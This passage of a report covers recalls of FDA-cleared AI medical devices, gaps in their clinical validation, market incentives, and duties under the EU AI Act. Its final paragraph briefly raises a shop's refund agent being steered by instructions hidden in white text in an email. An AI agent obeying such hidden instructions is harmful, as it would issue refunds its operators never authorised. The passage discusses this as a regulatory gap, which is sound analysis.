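*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) compared a list of 950 FDA-cleared AI devices with the agency's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been involved in a total of 182 recall events. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of these events. A recall does not always remove a device from hospitals, since the maker can often fix the fault on site.

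About 43% of the recall events happened within a year of clearance, roughly double the figure for all 510(k) devices. But only 3.4% of the AI devices had a recall in their first year, and some devices had several, so a few products account for a large share of the events.

The researchers also checked whether the FDA's public summaries reported any clinical validation, meaning a test on patients or their past records. Devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, clearance period and medical specialty. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of those from private ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push public companies to launch quickly, similar to the deadline pressure on a heater manufacturer. But public companies may also sell more units, giving users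 more chances to find a fault, and the study did not adjust for sales.

It did not adjust for hardware either, and newer evidence suggests that hardware matters a lot. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices until August 2024, by which time 43 had been recalled. The recall rate was 12.1% for devices that combined software with equipment and 2.1% for software alone.

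They then estimated the risk for otherwise similar devices, using a radiology machine with built-in AI and no reported problems as the example:

| Clinical performance study | Number of devices | Share recalled | Estimated first-year risk for the example device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| None | 218 | 7.8% | 4.9% |
| Information missing | 180 | 7.2% | 5.4% |

In the raw figures, devices without a clinical study were three times as likely to be recalled. Among similar devices, their estimated risk was only about a third higher, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped almost completely. Ren and colleagues still report an association for devices with missing information, but they required only an 80% probability that the risk was higher. Clinical studies may well prevent recalls, but the newer evidence for this is weaker than the 2025 study suggested.

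The most common problem reported among the 43 recalled devices was usage, with 12 devices affected because people did not use them as their makers expected. Testing accuracy on stored scans would miss such a problem, just as the tests on concrete missed the heater's trouble with deep carpets.

### What regulators require and what builders do unasked

The FDA requires the makers of most AI devices to show equivalence to an existing device, do some testing and report malfunctions after launch. It recommends trials that follow patients forward in time but does not generally require them. Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for such trials among 1,357 devices authorised by 5 December 2025. They could link only 34 to a registered trial and three to a study of outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or serious illness.

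These figures differ from the 505 devices for which Ren and colleagues' data included a clinical performance study, mostly because of definitions. A company can measure accuracy on old scans without registering a trial. Abulibdeh and colleagues would also have missed trials that appeared in neither the FDA summaries nor their literature search. And for software that only measures the size of a heart chamber, it may make more sense to test accuracy than deaths. Even so, three devices out of 1,357 is very few.

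Financial incentives help explain why companies stop at FDA clearance. According to Abulibdeh and colleagues, investors in medical AI start-ups value clearance far more than evidence of benefit to patients, and payment rules often cover cleared devices even without such evidence. A company that pays for a trial therefore risks a bad result and may not gain any sales.

Hospitals do not always make up for this as customers. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. More than half of American hospitals had adopted it. An outside evaluation found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. The need was clear and urgent, but hospitals evidently bought the software without making sure it met that need.

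Builders do some safety work that no regulator demands. Eighteen of the 30 agents in the 2025 index had a programme for receiving reports of security flaws, and some medical companies ran trials they could have avoided. But medical companies consistently produced the comparison they needed for clearance and much less often produced optional evidence. Enterprise platforms obtained the security certificates their customers wanted but rarely published tests of what their agents might do. Builders in both industries responded to specific demands, and having a defined user did not by itself lead them to do much more.

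### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act divides legal duties along the supply chain. It distinguishes the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of an AI system built on a model, and the deployer, an organisation that uses a system in its work. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed some of the duties in July 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates for AI systems, while artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* gives the starting date for models. On 5 December 2026 the position was as follows:

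| Who | Main duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model and inform companies that build on it. For the most powerful models, also assess and reduce large-scale risks | Since 2 August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Provider of a chatbot or content generator | Tell people that they are dealing with AI, and mark generated content so that software can detect it | Since 2 August 2026. Older generators had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks |
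| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, check data, keep logs, allow human oversight and supply instructions | From 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices |
| Deployer | Label deepfakes. For high-risk systems, follow the instructions and oversee their use | Labelling since 2 August 2026, and the rest from the same dates as for high-risk providers |

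Some uses of AI are illegal for everyone. Since 2 December 2026, these have included making sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

The European Commission can now evaluate AI models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, August 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

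The postponement gives companies that sell software for sorting job applicants another year before the high-risk rules apply to them, even though Europe now enforces duties on companies whose models have no fixed purpose. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that technical standards were late and that national governments had not set up the necessary authorities in time. In the meantime, medical AI still has to meet separate European rules for medical devices.

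According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), stand-alone high-risk systems already on the market by 2 December 2027 have to comply with the Act's high-risk rules only if their design changes substantially after that date, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

Enforcement may also be weaker for builders than for laboratories. The AI Office supervises AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, such as ChatGPT Agent, while national authorities supervise most others. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese outlet Yicai.

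Under the Act, a company that adapts an existing AI system for a high-risk use also takes on a provider's duties. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* covers cases such as an employer adapting a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants. The employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the chatbot's original provider must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the employer access for testing.

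But the original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A laboratory could therefore add a sentence to its terms of use and leave the employer to deal with the hazard. A separate rule limits this exemption by requiring a company that sells a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its model supplier about the information and technical access the company needs to comply.

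These information-sharing rules apply from December 2027, along with the rest of the high-risk rules. In June 2026 the AI Office was still drafting guidance on them, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). Until the rules apply, a builder that thinks a model maker has given it inadequate documentation can complain to the AI Office through a channel that opened in August.

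The shop with the refund agent would gain little from the high-risk rules even after 2027, because issuing refunds is probably not a high-risk use. The model maker would still have to document its model for the product builder. But any limit on the refunds would depend on the companies' contracts, and on whether one of them had considered that an email could contain instructions hidden in white text.
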